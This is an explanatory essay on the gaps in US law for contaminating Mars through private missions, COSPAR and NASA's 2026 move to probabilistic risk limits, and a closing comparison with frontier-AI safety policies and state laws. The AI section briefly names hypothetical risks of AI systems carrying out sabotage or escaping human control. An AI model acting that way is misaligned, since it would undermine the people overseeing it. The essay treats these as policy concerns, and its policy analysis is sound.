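Unlike the tardigrades, the car was not a secret. SpaceX had publicized it for weeks, and the FAA licensed the launch. The risk to Mars was also small, because the car was not aimed at the planet and stayed at least about 7 million kilometres away on its first approach, in 2020. The astronomer Hanno Rein and his colleagues calculated that the car has about a 6% chance of hitting Earth and a 2.5% chance of hitting Venus over the next million years.

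The launch showed that a private company could now send an unsterilized object as far as Mars. If SpaceX had wanted to land the car there, the FAA would have had to decide whether it had the power to object.

### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for everything their companies and nonprofits do in space. They must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty, including the duty to avoid harmful contamination. Private missions also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty."

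Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. As The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* describes it, companies could go, but their governments would be responsible for their activities there.

The treaty does not say which state is the appropriate one. The United States licensed Beresheet's launch, but the lander's operator and builder were Israeli. In June 2019 Israel notified the United Nations that the lander was its own. Both countries were arguably responsible, which made it easier for each to leave the checking to the other.

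In the United States, Congress has divided the work among three agencies. The FAA licenses launches and reentries, the FCC licenses radio transmissions, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that photograph Earth. NASA knows far more about contamination than any of them, but Locke and colleagues point out that it has no legal mandate to make companies follow its policy.

### What a private Mars landing would need

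Suppose that an American company wants to land its own spacecraft on Mars, launching from Florida without NASA's help. COSPAR would expect it to meet the limits for Category IV, such as no more than 300,000 spores on the lander's surfaces. The company would have to go through these steps:

1. **Payload review.** The company describes the spacecraft to the FAA, including its owner, size, hazardous materials and planned operations. The current launch regulation, Part 450, also asks what the payload is made of and whether it carries anyone else's cargo.
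2. **Consultation.** The FAA passes the description to other agencies, which can include NASA and the Departments of State and Defense. It assumes that the answer will be yes unless someone raises a concern about safety, property, national security, foreign policy or international obligations. Contamination would come under international obligations.
3. **Launch licence.** The rocket's operator certifies that the application is true and complete.
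4. **Other licences.** The company needs an FCC licence for its radio, and possibly one from Commerce for its cameras. Neither is meant to control microbes.
5. **Flight and landing.** The FAA's authority ends once the rocket has put the spacecraft on its planned path. A House committee wrote in 1997 that the agency had "no authority to license or regulate" what happens between launch and reentry. No agency has clear power to make the company change course, avoid an icy landing site or hand over its spore counts.
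6. **Return.** If the company brings anything back, it needs a reentry licence, which can trigger an environmental review. Harris (2023), in *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier*, notes that the law on these reviews covers contamination of Earth but not of other worlds.

None of these steps explicitly requires the company to count spores. The government's main power is to block the launch at the second step, and even that is open to challenge. Ground Based Space Matters argues that the law lets the FAA stop a launch only for reasons such as public safety, national security and foreign policy. The FAA's regulations add international obligations to the list. Another section of the same law requires the Transportation Department to act consistently with treaties, which supports the agency's position. Nobody has tested the question in court.

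The process may soon become less demanding. In July 2026 the FAA proposed cutting back environmental reviews of launches and reentries (Howell, *The US government wants to bypass environmental laws for commercial launches*, 2026). Five more proposals to speed up licensing under Part 450 followed in October (SatNews, *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes to Streamline Part 450 Commercial Launch*, 2026).

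A company that uses NASA resources must make "reasonable efforts" to follow measures broadly consistent with COSPAR's policy or NASA's own. This is weaker than the requirement for NASA's own missions, and a company can avoid it by not using NASA resources.

### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX is the company most likely to test these rules. In 2016 it announced Red Dragon, an uncrewed capsule that would land on Mars as early as 2018. NASA did not agree to fund the mission but did agree to help, including with advice on planetary protection. SpaceX dropped the project in 2017.

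In 2016 Musk presented a much larger plan, for a city on Mars supplied by a giant reusable rocket now called Starship. The schedule has slipped repeatedly. In May 2025 he gave SpaceX about an even chance of sending uncrewed Starships to Mars at the end of 2026. In February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon and would start work on a Mars city in about five to seven years.

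Musk has shown little attachment to the contamination rules and has said that he doesn't think there is life on Mars. Even if he is right, a dirty Starship could spoil the search for traces of past life. SpaceX has a practical reason to cooperate, since NASA is a major customer and is paying it to build a lunar lander. But NASA would have less leverage if it wanted the Mars landing to go ahead as much as SpaceX did.

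### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2020 the White House published a National Strategy for Planetary Protection. It called for agencies to update the payload review and to develop guidelines for private missions with industry's help. It gave no agency new legal powers, which only Congress can grant. More than two years later, Harris found that planetary protection on private missions was still unregulated and that the subject was "off elected officials' radar."

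Congress has argued for years about who should supervise new kinds of private space activity, such as refuelling satellites or mining the Moon. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes this dispute. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to propose a system, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation as the supervisor. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill to give it the role almost passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and both stalled.

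President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering Commerce in August 2025 to propose a way to authorize activities that Article VI covers but existing regulations do not. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) sets out a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification." A company applies once, and Commerce circulates the application to other agencies. Commerce presumes approval and must decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree.

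The proposal does not mention planetary protection, contamination or Mars. Someone at NASA who was worried about a dirty lander would have several difficulties:

- NASA's stated role is to protect the safety of government space operations. Treaty obligations are the State Department's job.
- Commerce can refuse an application on only four grounds. The relevant one is that the mission is likely to make the United States violate its international obligations or damage its foreign relations.
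- An agency that wants a condition must show that the risk is "specific and compelling," that the condition would work, and that no existing measure or less restrictive one would do. "Generalized concerns" are not enough.

An anticipatory rule would struggle to pass this test. Nobody has observed harm from contamination or can measure the chance that Earth microbes will grow on Mars, so an official would find it hard to call the risk specific. The certification puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to apply the standards, whereas Sagan and his colleagues in the 1960s put it on anyone who wanted to relax them.

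Supervision after approval would rest mainly on "periodic attestations" and limited reporting, with closer review if there were credible signs that a company had broken its commitments. This would be more than the present system provides, since it has almost no supervision after launch. However, a company that disliked the conditions could opt out and use the existing licences.

Swope (2026) warns in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* that the scheme may add to the uncertainty it is meant to reduce. Freeman writes in *Cleared for Launch* that the Commerce Department appears to be bypassing the law on how agencies make rules. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, has not decided whether legislation is needed as well.

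The Department of Commerce is going ahead with a trial. It selected four participants in November 2026 and published a draft application form for comment, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*.

### How Britain handles it

British law has covered contamination by private space missions since the Outer Space Act of 1986. The act requires British companies to hold a licence to operate a spacecraft or carry out any other activity in space. The licence can require the company to "prevent the contamination of outer space," let inspectors examine its facilities and equipment, and get approval before departing from its planned orbit. The regulator can therefore set conditions for the whole mission, while the FAA has to rely on its decision before launch.

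Guidance for operators is more recent. The UK Space Agency's *Technical Framework on Lunar Operations*, published on 23 November 2026, covers missions to the Moon and beyond and refers companies to advice on planetary protection.

The act does not define contamination or set a limit, and no British company has landed on another world, so nobody knows how strict the regulator would be. Inspectors might also have missed a few tardigrades in a roll of tape. But British officials would not have had to debate whether they had the authority to regulate contamination.

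### The argument over new licences

Some opponents of a new licence say the treaty doesn't require one. Ground Based Space Matters argues that the clause on harmful contamination binds governments and has no effect on companies until Congress turns it into law. Congress would first have to choose between protecting science and encouraging settlement. Congress has already told NASA to promote human habitation on Mars, which suggests that it doesn't regard microbes as harmful.

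This is a reasonable account of why the FAA's power is doubtful, but a poor argument for leaving the law as it is. Article VI makes the government responsible for a company's actions. If the United States can't control those actions until Congress acts, the treaty gives Congress a reason to act. Congress could still decide that a few microbes on Mars are acceptable, and companies would then know what the law allowed.

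Cost is a stronger objection. One company representative told Locke and colleagues that planetary protection could take up 40% of its mission's budget. The other estimates they collected for Mars missions ranged from 3 to 14%. Others said that the rules hold back the search for life and were never meant for missions without a scientific purpose. An article in The Space Review argues that decontamination and government fees could cost startups millions of dollars, and that the whole industry should not be punished for what a few people did. It argues for clearer disclosure rules and penalties for individuals instead.

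That seems about right for the Moon. An expensive cleaning requirement would not have stopped Spivack, who hid his cargo on purpose, and microbes can't grow on the lunar surface anyway. Penalties are less useful for Mars, because a fine cannot remove microbes that have started to multiply, so the government would need to check the spacecraft before launch.

The Space Review also makes a diplomatic case for oversight. The United States has persuaded other countries to follow voluntary rules in space largely by following them itself. If it lets its companies ignore COSPAR, it will have trouble objecting when another country's companies do the same.

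Locke and colleagues consider a possible compromise that would hold companies to the same goals as NASA but let them choose their own methods. A company might sterilize only the parts that touch the ground, for example, or land where its microbes are least likely to grow. The regulator would then have to judge unfamiliar methods, and Locke and colleagues warn that it may lack the expertise. NASA has most of that expertise, so the regulator would probably have to depend on its advice.

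## Whether Mars is overprotected, and the 2026 turn to risk calculations

Scientists as well as companies have criticized the Mars rules. In 2013 the astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Geoscience* that the rules were restricting exploration unnecessarily. According to *Researchers call for rethinking efforts to prevent interplanetary contamination* (2013), they thought NASA's "detailed and expensive" efforts to keep microbes off the planet were making missions to search for life "unviable".

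Their central argument was that if Earth microbes can thrive on Mars, they are almost certainly there already, and if they can't, it doesn't matter how many more arrive. Robert Zubrin, who wants people to settle Mars, has long made similar arguments, mainly against quarantining samples.

Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and her predecessor John Rummel replied in the same journal later that year. The two sides argued again in *Astrobiology* in 2017, after Fairén and several colleagues proposed relaxing the cleanliness rules so robots could look for life in special regions before astronauts arrived.

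### Whether Earth life is already there

Asteroid impacts have thrown rocks from Earth into space, and over billions of years some of them have probably landed on Mars with microbes inside.

But it is much harder for a rock to travel from Earth to Mars than from Mars to Earth. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping Mars's, and the rock also has to get through a thick atmosphere. Only very large impacts can launch one, and most of those happened early in the solar system's history. Scientists have identified hundreds of Martian meteorites on Earth, but no rover has found a rock from Earth on Mars.

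Any microbe that survived the trip would also have landed at random, usually somewhere it could not grow. A spacecraft sent to dig for ice would take its microbes, after a journey of only months, to one of the places on Mars where they would be most likely to grow. So the dilemma leaves out the possibility that Earth microbes could grow in a few places that none has yet reached alive.

The meteorite argument still deserves some weight. Someone who is 90% sure that meteorites have already delivered every microbe that could grow on Mars should cut their risk estimate tenfold. In the old contamination formula, that would justify allowing ten times as many spores, or one fewer period of heating, but not abandoning the limits.

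Critics also point to earlier spacecraft. Doran and Olson-Francis count only ten successful soft landings on Mars and four unintentional impacts. If each of the ten landers had carried 500,000 spores, today's overall limit, and the spores were spread evenly over the planet, there would be one for every 29 square kilometres.

Most of the spores probably stayed close to the landers. The study reported in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) found that spores dispersing from a spacecraft are unlikely to contaminate samples that scientists later collect to look for life. This helps both sides, because it makes earlier landers less likely to have already spoiled Mars, but also suggests that a somewhat dirtier lander would do little harm beyond its landing site unless its microbes multiplied.

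### Whether contamination would matter

The critics' strongest argument is that Earth microbes could not thrive on Mars. Few specialists expect growth on the dry, irradiated surface that covers most of the planet. But the argument is much weaker for special regions, which COSPAR singles out partly because Earth microbes might grow there. Those are the places Fairén and his colleagues most want robots to visit.

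Even if the critics are right about growth, a mission looking for life still has to be clean to avoid a false discovery.

Fairén and his colleagues proposed that scientists could recognize contamination by sequencing any DNA they found and comparing it with the DNA of known organisms. Rummel and Conley saw major risks in relying on this method, especially in a special region that Earth life had already contaminated.

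How well the comparison would work depends on what Martian life is like. If it doesn't use DNA, nobody would confuse it with an Earth microbe, but a DNA sequencer would detect only the contamination. If it descends from microbes that travelled between the planets, its DNA might resemble that of one of the many Earth species that biologists have never sequenced. Billions of years of separation would probably leave a clear difference, but a more recent transfer might not.

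The critics' arguments about meteorites and genes therefore partly conflict. The more often the planets have exchanged life, the harder it is to tell a Martian organism from a contaminant. Comparing genes also doesn't help if Earth microbes have overrun the native microbes before anyone takes a sample.

### What compliance costs

The European Space Agency has tried to measure the cost of planetary protection. In *Testing the hypothesis*, a presentation to COSPAR's panel, Sinibaldi (2026) counted staff, facilities, supplies and changes to each spacecraft's design and operation. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, Blizovsky (2026) reports another ESA estimate for the Trace Gas Orbiter.

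| Mission | Type | Estimated share of mission cost |
|---|---|---|
| JUICE | Orbiter to Jupiter's icy moons | Well below 1% |
| Trace Gas Orbiter | Mars orbiter | Below 1% |
| Schiaparelli | Mars lander | Up to or around 5% |
| Rosalind Franklin | Mars rover that will look for life | Up to or around 5% |
| Beagle 2 | Mars lander | Perhaps 10 to 15% |

More than half of the landers' cost went to facilities and developing new methods. Beagle 2, launched in 2003, was expensive partly because its backers had to pay for Europe's first very clean facility for assembling a Mars lander. The owners decommissioned that facility because it was too small for the later ExoMars rover.

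The Rosalind Franklin rover is an example of what the money pays for. The parts that will handle its samples may carry no more than 0.03 spores per square metre, a ten-thousandth of the usual limit. Laboratory staff have run about 12,205 tests on the rover and the module that will carry it to Mars. About nine planetary protection engineers and five laboratory technicians have supported the mission.

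These estimates warrant caution. Sinibaldi works in ESA's safety office and began by arguing that planetary protection makes exploration cheaper. ESA's contracts prevented him from publishing the sums, so outsiders cannot check the percentages. He also acknowledged that some costs were hidden, especially for older missions.

People usually say that planetary protection made up about 10% of Viking's cost, but that figure is hard to trace to any accounts. Any estimate would depend on how it counted the heat-resistant parts and whether it included sterilizing the life-detection instruments, which the biologists would have wanted sterilized anyway.

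A cost of 5% is modest. If every lander cost the same, abolishing the requirements would pay for one extra lander for every 19 that agencies now fly. "Unviable" also seems too strong, since Rosalind Franklin is a life-detection mission and the requirements account for no more than about 5% of its cost. Rummel and Conley replied in 2017 that Fairén and his colleagues had not shown that clean spacecraft were unaffordable.

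However, the estimates leave out missions that nobody proposed because the rules looked too demanding. None of the three European landers was meant for a special region, where a lander that did not look for life would face much stricter limits than usual. Engineers sterilized only the digging arm of NASA's Phoenix, which suggests that even these limits can be manageable. The critics have a stronger case about the places that missions avoid, such as the dark streaks that Curiosity's mission stayed away from, than about money.

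### Whether astronauts make the rules pointless

Fairén and his colleagues argued that planetary protection as we know it would end once an astronaut set foot on Mars. They concluded that scientists should send robots to the special regions first, even if they are less clean than the current rules require.

Crews would certainly bring far more microbes than robotic missions, and their spacecraft would not be sealed. In slides for the National Academies, NASA calls astronauts "biogenerators" and says the contamination threat from a crewed mission is orders of magnitude greater than from a robotic one.

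This is a strong argument for looking soon but a weaker one for using dirty robots. If crews are coming, the years before they land are the best chance to study an uncontaminated special region, and a dirty robot could spoil one early. Rummel and Conley replied that the critics had not explained why early contamination by robots would be better than later contamination by astronauts. They added that Earth microbes might damage resources that future settlers would need, such as water.

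Crewed missions also tend to slip, so relaxing the rules in anticipation could do permanent harm for a landing that is still decades away. Cowing (2026) reports in *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* that an international working group has started to consider which science should come first.

Some of the disagreement is about values. In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, the philosopher Likavčan (2025) criticizes people who treat other worlds as wilderness that humans should leave alone. One of them, Woodruff Sullivan, wants a rule against physical or biological harm to any planetary body. Likavčan prefers practical protocols to absolute duties, though he thinks an active role in space gives people more responsibility to act with foresight.

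His criticism is less of a problem for COSPAR, which protects Mars only for a limited time, so that scientists can study it. Someone who sees the solar system as a place to build might still want to study Mars before building there.

### How NASA and COSPAR came to the same number

In January 2026, Benardini and colleagues told COSPAR's panel that the existing Mars rules did not work for crewed missions, missions that would make supplies from Martian materials, or robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of surface area.

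The last of these is puzzling because Curiosity's spore counts imply about 2,600 square metres of landed surface, and it used only 19% of its surface limit. NASA may be measuring the area differently.

The case for changing the rules for crews was much clearer. For a robotic lander, Benardini and colleagues traced the aim of avoiding harmful contamination to a limit of 500,000 spores, and then to an instruction to bake a rover's wiring at 150°C for 25 hours. For a crewed mission, they put a question mark beside the acceptable probability of contamination and marked every later step "TBD".

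That August, NASA advertised for outside specialists to join M-FORCE, the team that later met in Cleveland. Its members would reassess the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive on Mars and grow there (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). The review would cover orbiters and Category IVa landers, but not landers that look for life or enter special regions. Applications closed on 11 September and the work was due to end in November, which left the team less than 12 weeks to address questions on which earlier estimates had differed by a factor of billions.

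Administrator Isaacman's directive appeared on 29 September, the day COSPAR's panel endorsed its own proposal. Both set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. But Isaacman wants NASA to replace what he called "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules" with modelling, except for missions searching for life, while COSPAR's panel would keep its prescriptive rules and add a probabilistic alternative. To use it, a mission would have to show that the chance of "a contamination event" over 50 years was no more than 1 in 10,000.

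Because the risk calculation is optional, it can only loosen the rules or leave them as they are. Teams that can easily meet the limit of 300,000 spores have no reason to build an elaborate model, so the missions that use the calculation will mostly be ones that would have failed to meet the limit. Allowing this may be sensible, because the limit never had a strong justification of its own.

NASA does not seem to have published M-FORCE's findings or the recommendations that Isaacman wanted by December 2026. COSPAR's Bureau, which must approve the panel's Mars proposal, does not seem to have announced a decision by early December either. The proposal has waited more than two months, while in 2025 the Bureau approved the icy-world rules about a month after the panel endorsed them.

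### Isaacman's history of the rule

Isaacman presented the limit as a return to COSPAR's original standard. The text of the directive, which Cowing published, differs from the record on several points:

| Isaacman's account | The record |
|---|---|
| COSPAR originally limited the chance of exposing a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. | In 1964 COSPAR limited the chance that a lander had a single living organism aboard, whether or not it could grow. |
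| The figure was "simply based on" what dry heat could achieve. | Dry heat probably influenced the figure, but COSPAR's advisers derived it from a total acceptable risk. |
| COSPAR made the rules progressively more conservative. | COSPAR tightened them for special regions, but after 1992 most landers no longer needed Viking's baking. |
| The "original 50-year" period of biological exploration is coming to an end. | The period in COSPAR's 1969 objective was 20 years and ended in 1988. The present 50 years start again at each launch. |

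The most important difference is in what COSPAR limited. If we use NASA's Viking figure for the chance of growth, a lander that just met the 1964 limit had at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of contaminating Mars. Isaacman's baseline allows a chance a million times higher.

Isaacman was probably repeating a common simplification. *Developing a probabilistic approach to planetary protection* (Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues, 2025) also describes the first guidelines as probabilistic, with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

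A closer precedent is Viking's allocation of a 1 in 10,000 contamination risk to each launch. That was a share of the 1 in 1,000 that COSPAR's 1969 objective allowed for all missions together. Isaacman brought back the allowance for each mission without the limit on the total.

The point about the 50-year period is partly right. The period has ended for the Viking landers, which launched in 1975, but it runs until 2070 for Perseverance. Doran and Olson-Francis also note that planners expected about 100 missions to Mars during the period. More than 60 have set out, but only about 24 have reached the planet's vicinity. Measured by missions, this first stage of exploration is about a quarter complete.

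Isaacman also wrote that NASA's objective was "to further reduce this threshold". Taken literally, that would make the rule stricter, because a lower threshold allows less risk. But the rest of the directive is about exploring faster, so he may have meant that NASA would reduce the rule's burden.

### Adding up the missions

If each mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the chance that at least one of *n* missions does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This formula assumes the risks are independent, but they all depend on whether Earth microbes can grow on Mars.

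The last column below allows for this by assuming a 1% chance that growth is possible where spacecraft go. If it is, each mission has a 1% chance of contaminating the planet, so the overall risk per mission is still 1 in 10,000.

| Missions at the limit | Total risk, independent missions | Total risk, shared uncertainty about growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

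Ten missions at the limit would use up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000 that COSPAR set in 1969. To stay within it, 100 missions would need an average risk of about 1 in 100,000.

All the missions share the same uncertainty about whether growth is possible, so the total risk of contamination can never exceed 1%, which makes it look less alarming. But if growth is possible, 100 missions would have about a 63% chance of contaminating Mars. Nobody would learn this gradually from small accidents, because the first case of growth might do permanent damage.

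Many missions would be well below the limit, so these totals are upper estimates for missions that comply. A thousand missions is far more than space agencies plan, but it is not far-fetched for SpaceX, because supplying a city on Mars would take thousands of flights.

It is also unclear what would count as one mission. If a company treated ten cargo ships as a single mission, they would share one allowance of 1 in 10,000, but if it registered them separately, each ship would have its own. The old system avoided this problem by dividing up a fixed total.

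### Whether the guesswork is over

NASA's advisers turned against the old formula because nobody could measure the chance of growth. Some of the other inputs are now much better, because scientists have decades of data on Martian weather, dust and radiation, and engineers have more experience modelling how spacecraft fail. Europa Clipper's team showed that a modern mission can complete this kind of calculation.

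But that team didn't have to estimate growth in its final calculation, because it counted any living microbe that reached liquid water as contamination. A Mars team could do something similar by counting any living microbe that reached a special region. It would then need to know where those regions are and how far wind can carry a living microbe. Both questions are difficult, but scientists can study them.

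If COSPAR defines "a contamination event" to mean growth, missions will again have to estimate the probability of growth, which nobody has measured.

Benardini and colleagues left the question open in January, listing "Probability of growth?" among the next steps for a new Mars model, with COSPAR's temperature and water limits as a possible starting point. The list also included models of the atmosphere, geology, hardware, and groups of microbes other than spores. In June, a National Academies committee met to set priorities for research on survival and growth. Its agenda, in Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* (2026), included proposals for studies that might be needed before anyone could develop such a model. Isaacman adopted the numerical baseline less than four months later.

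Official estimates of the chance of growth have differed by far more than a factor of a thousand, and a hypothetical crewed mission shows how much could depend on that chance. Four astronauts carry about 160 trillion bacteria between them. If one in a million gets outside alive, that is 160 million. In 1978, advisers proposed 1 in 10 billion as an upper bound on the chance that each would grow on the Martian surface. At that figure, the estimated chance of contamination is about 1.6%, or 160 times the limit. If the chance of growth is a thousand times lower, the estimate falls to about a sixth of the limit, and the mission passes.

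Blizovsky asks how anyone will validate the models. Nobody can test a model's final estimate directly, because an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance would probably not occur in a thousand missions. Reviewers can check the parts, such as how many spores die in simulated sunlight, and see whether changing a doubtful input changes the result. They should also settle the inputs before anyone knows whether the mission passes, unlike Europa Clipper's team, which revised several after missing its target.

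One advantage of a calculation over a spore limit is that engineers would again have to state their assumptions. They would still be guessing in places, but readers of a published model could see where. Another advantage is that a model could give credit for a safer landing site or a more reliable parachute, neither of which changes a spore count.

### Rules for crews

COSPAR has had guidelines for crewed missions to Mars since 2008. NASA based a directive on them but has since cancelled it. One of COSPAR's principles was that astronauts' greater ability to search for life helps only if people control and understand the contamination they bring. Another was that crews or their equipment would inevitably come into contact with Martian material.

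These principles are reasonable, but NASA concedes in its slides that the guidelines lack the detail engineers need. An engineer could not use them to design an airlock, for example. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry, Race and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of workshops held to identify what is missing. Topics included how to monitor microbes and the crew's health, how spacecraft systems could limit leaks, and how contamination travels on Mars.

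COSPAR's policy also states that its goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission". Yet while the probabilistic approach was still under discussion, Doran and Olson-Francis described it as an opening for creative ways to accommodate crews. The two positions are compatible if the approach changes how a mission shows that it is safe without raising the acceptable risk. Without a limit on total risk, it is hard to tell whether the acceptable risk has risen.

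Zoning is one possible compromise. The National Academies (2025) committee on planetary protection planned to study a proposal for "human exploration zones". Crews could work in some areas, accepting that they would contaminate them, while other areas stayed clean for research. This would be more practical if spores remain close to a lander. Ultraviolet light kills many of those that blow away, though dust can shelter the rest.

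Crews and biologists will want many of the same places on Mars. Astronauts need ice for drinking water and fuel, and scientists would most like to look for life in ground that contains ice. Melting buried ice would create a warm, wet place near the crew, who would be the largest source of Earth microbes ever to reach Mars.

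## How AI rules written before a major accident compare

COSPAR and NASA have worked to limit contamination for more than 60 years, although they have never seen it do any harm. Rules for the most capable AI models are only a few years old, and they too mainly address disasters that haven't happened, such as an AI-designed pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

AI developers wrote the first of these rules for themselves. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do, and the developer says in advance what safeguards it plans to have by then. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, for AI systems that could:

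- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replace the few experts who can design new weapons of this kind
- carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

These promises have become weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026 the company has listed what it plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, expects some readers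 to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy.

The policy also became less prescriptive. Anthropic's earlier versions relied on fixed standards for each level of danger, while the current one recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. COSPAR's panel and NASA made a similar change for Mars seven months later, but they gave a figure, 1 in 10,000.

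### The laws and the standards

California's SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. Like Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, it leaves the details to others, in this case the companies it regulates.

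New York and Illinois followed. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has opened registration for developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
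| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Assessment and reduction of the most serious risks, and incident reports | Published in July 2025 and voluntary |

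Companies can sign the European code as one way to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Most large American developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May. At that rate, it was taking in $1 million about every 11 minutes, and the European maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

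Standards bodies have mostly described how to manage risk rather than how much is acceptable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, both from 2023, describe the processes organizations should have, but neither contains anything like planetary protection's spore limits. Europe's standards bodies are writing more detailed standards for the AI Act, but that work has run late. Anthropic would like standards bodies or auditors to judge developers' safety arguments, but says no well-established organizations or procedures yet exist for such outside reviews.

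### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how an anticipatory rule for AI can work. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets it. For that, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

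Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expected models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing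 is about where the research is heading.

It made sense to count expectations because test results show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had missed an acceleration before. A rule that required clear proof would take effect too late, as would a Mars rule that applied only after microbes had started to grow.

Outside evidence also put Anthropic close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's own figures, although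 most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart.

Anthropic stated an expectation, which is harder to check than a measurement, and did not specify in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The announcement also appeared in a document for investors, some of whom would welcome faster research. But meeting the threshold brings Anthropic extra work, so it had some reason not to declare the threshold met too early.

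That work includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of how its models behave and an outside review. The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. If the company had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors, its policy would commit it to delay as necessary until it could make a strong safety case, but only while it kept its lead.

Anthropic did slow down voluntarily later that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for AI laws and described steps the company was already taking. One was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, and said that no incident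 had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Planetary protection | Rules for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | COSPAR's scientists and agency appointees, mostly following NASA | Developers write their own thresholds; governments add duties to publish and report |
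| Who has to follow it | About a dozen space agencies and, less clearly, a few companies | A small number of large developers |
| What they lose | Often 3 to 14% of a Mars mission's budget | Little for publishing a framework, but possibly a commercial lead for delaying a model |
| What people measure | Spores that grow in a dish | Models' performance on tests and the pace of progress |
| How well that tracks harm | Poorly, because nobody has measured growth on Mars | Fairly well for some kinds of misuse, poorly for loss of control |
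| Whether outsiders can check | Seldom, because each country certifies its own missions | Partly, because some evaluators see private data |
| How fast the subject changes | Over decades | Over months |

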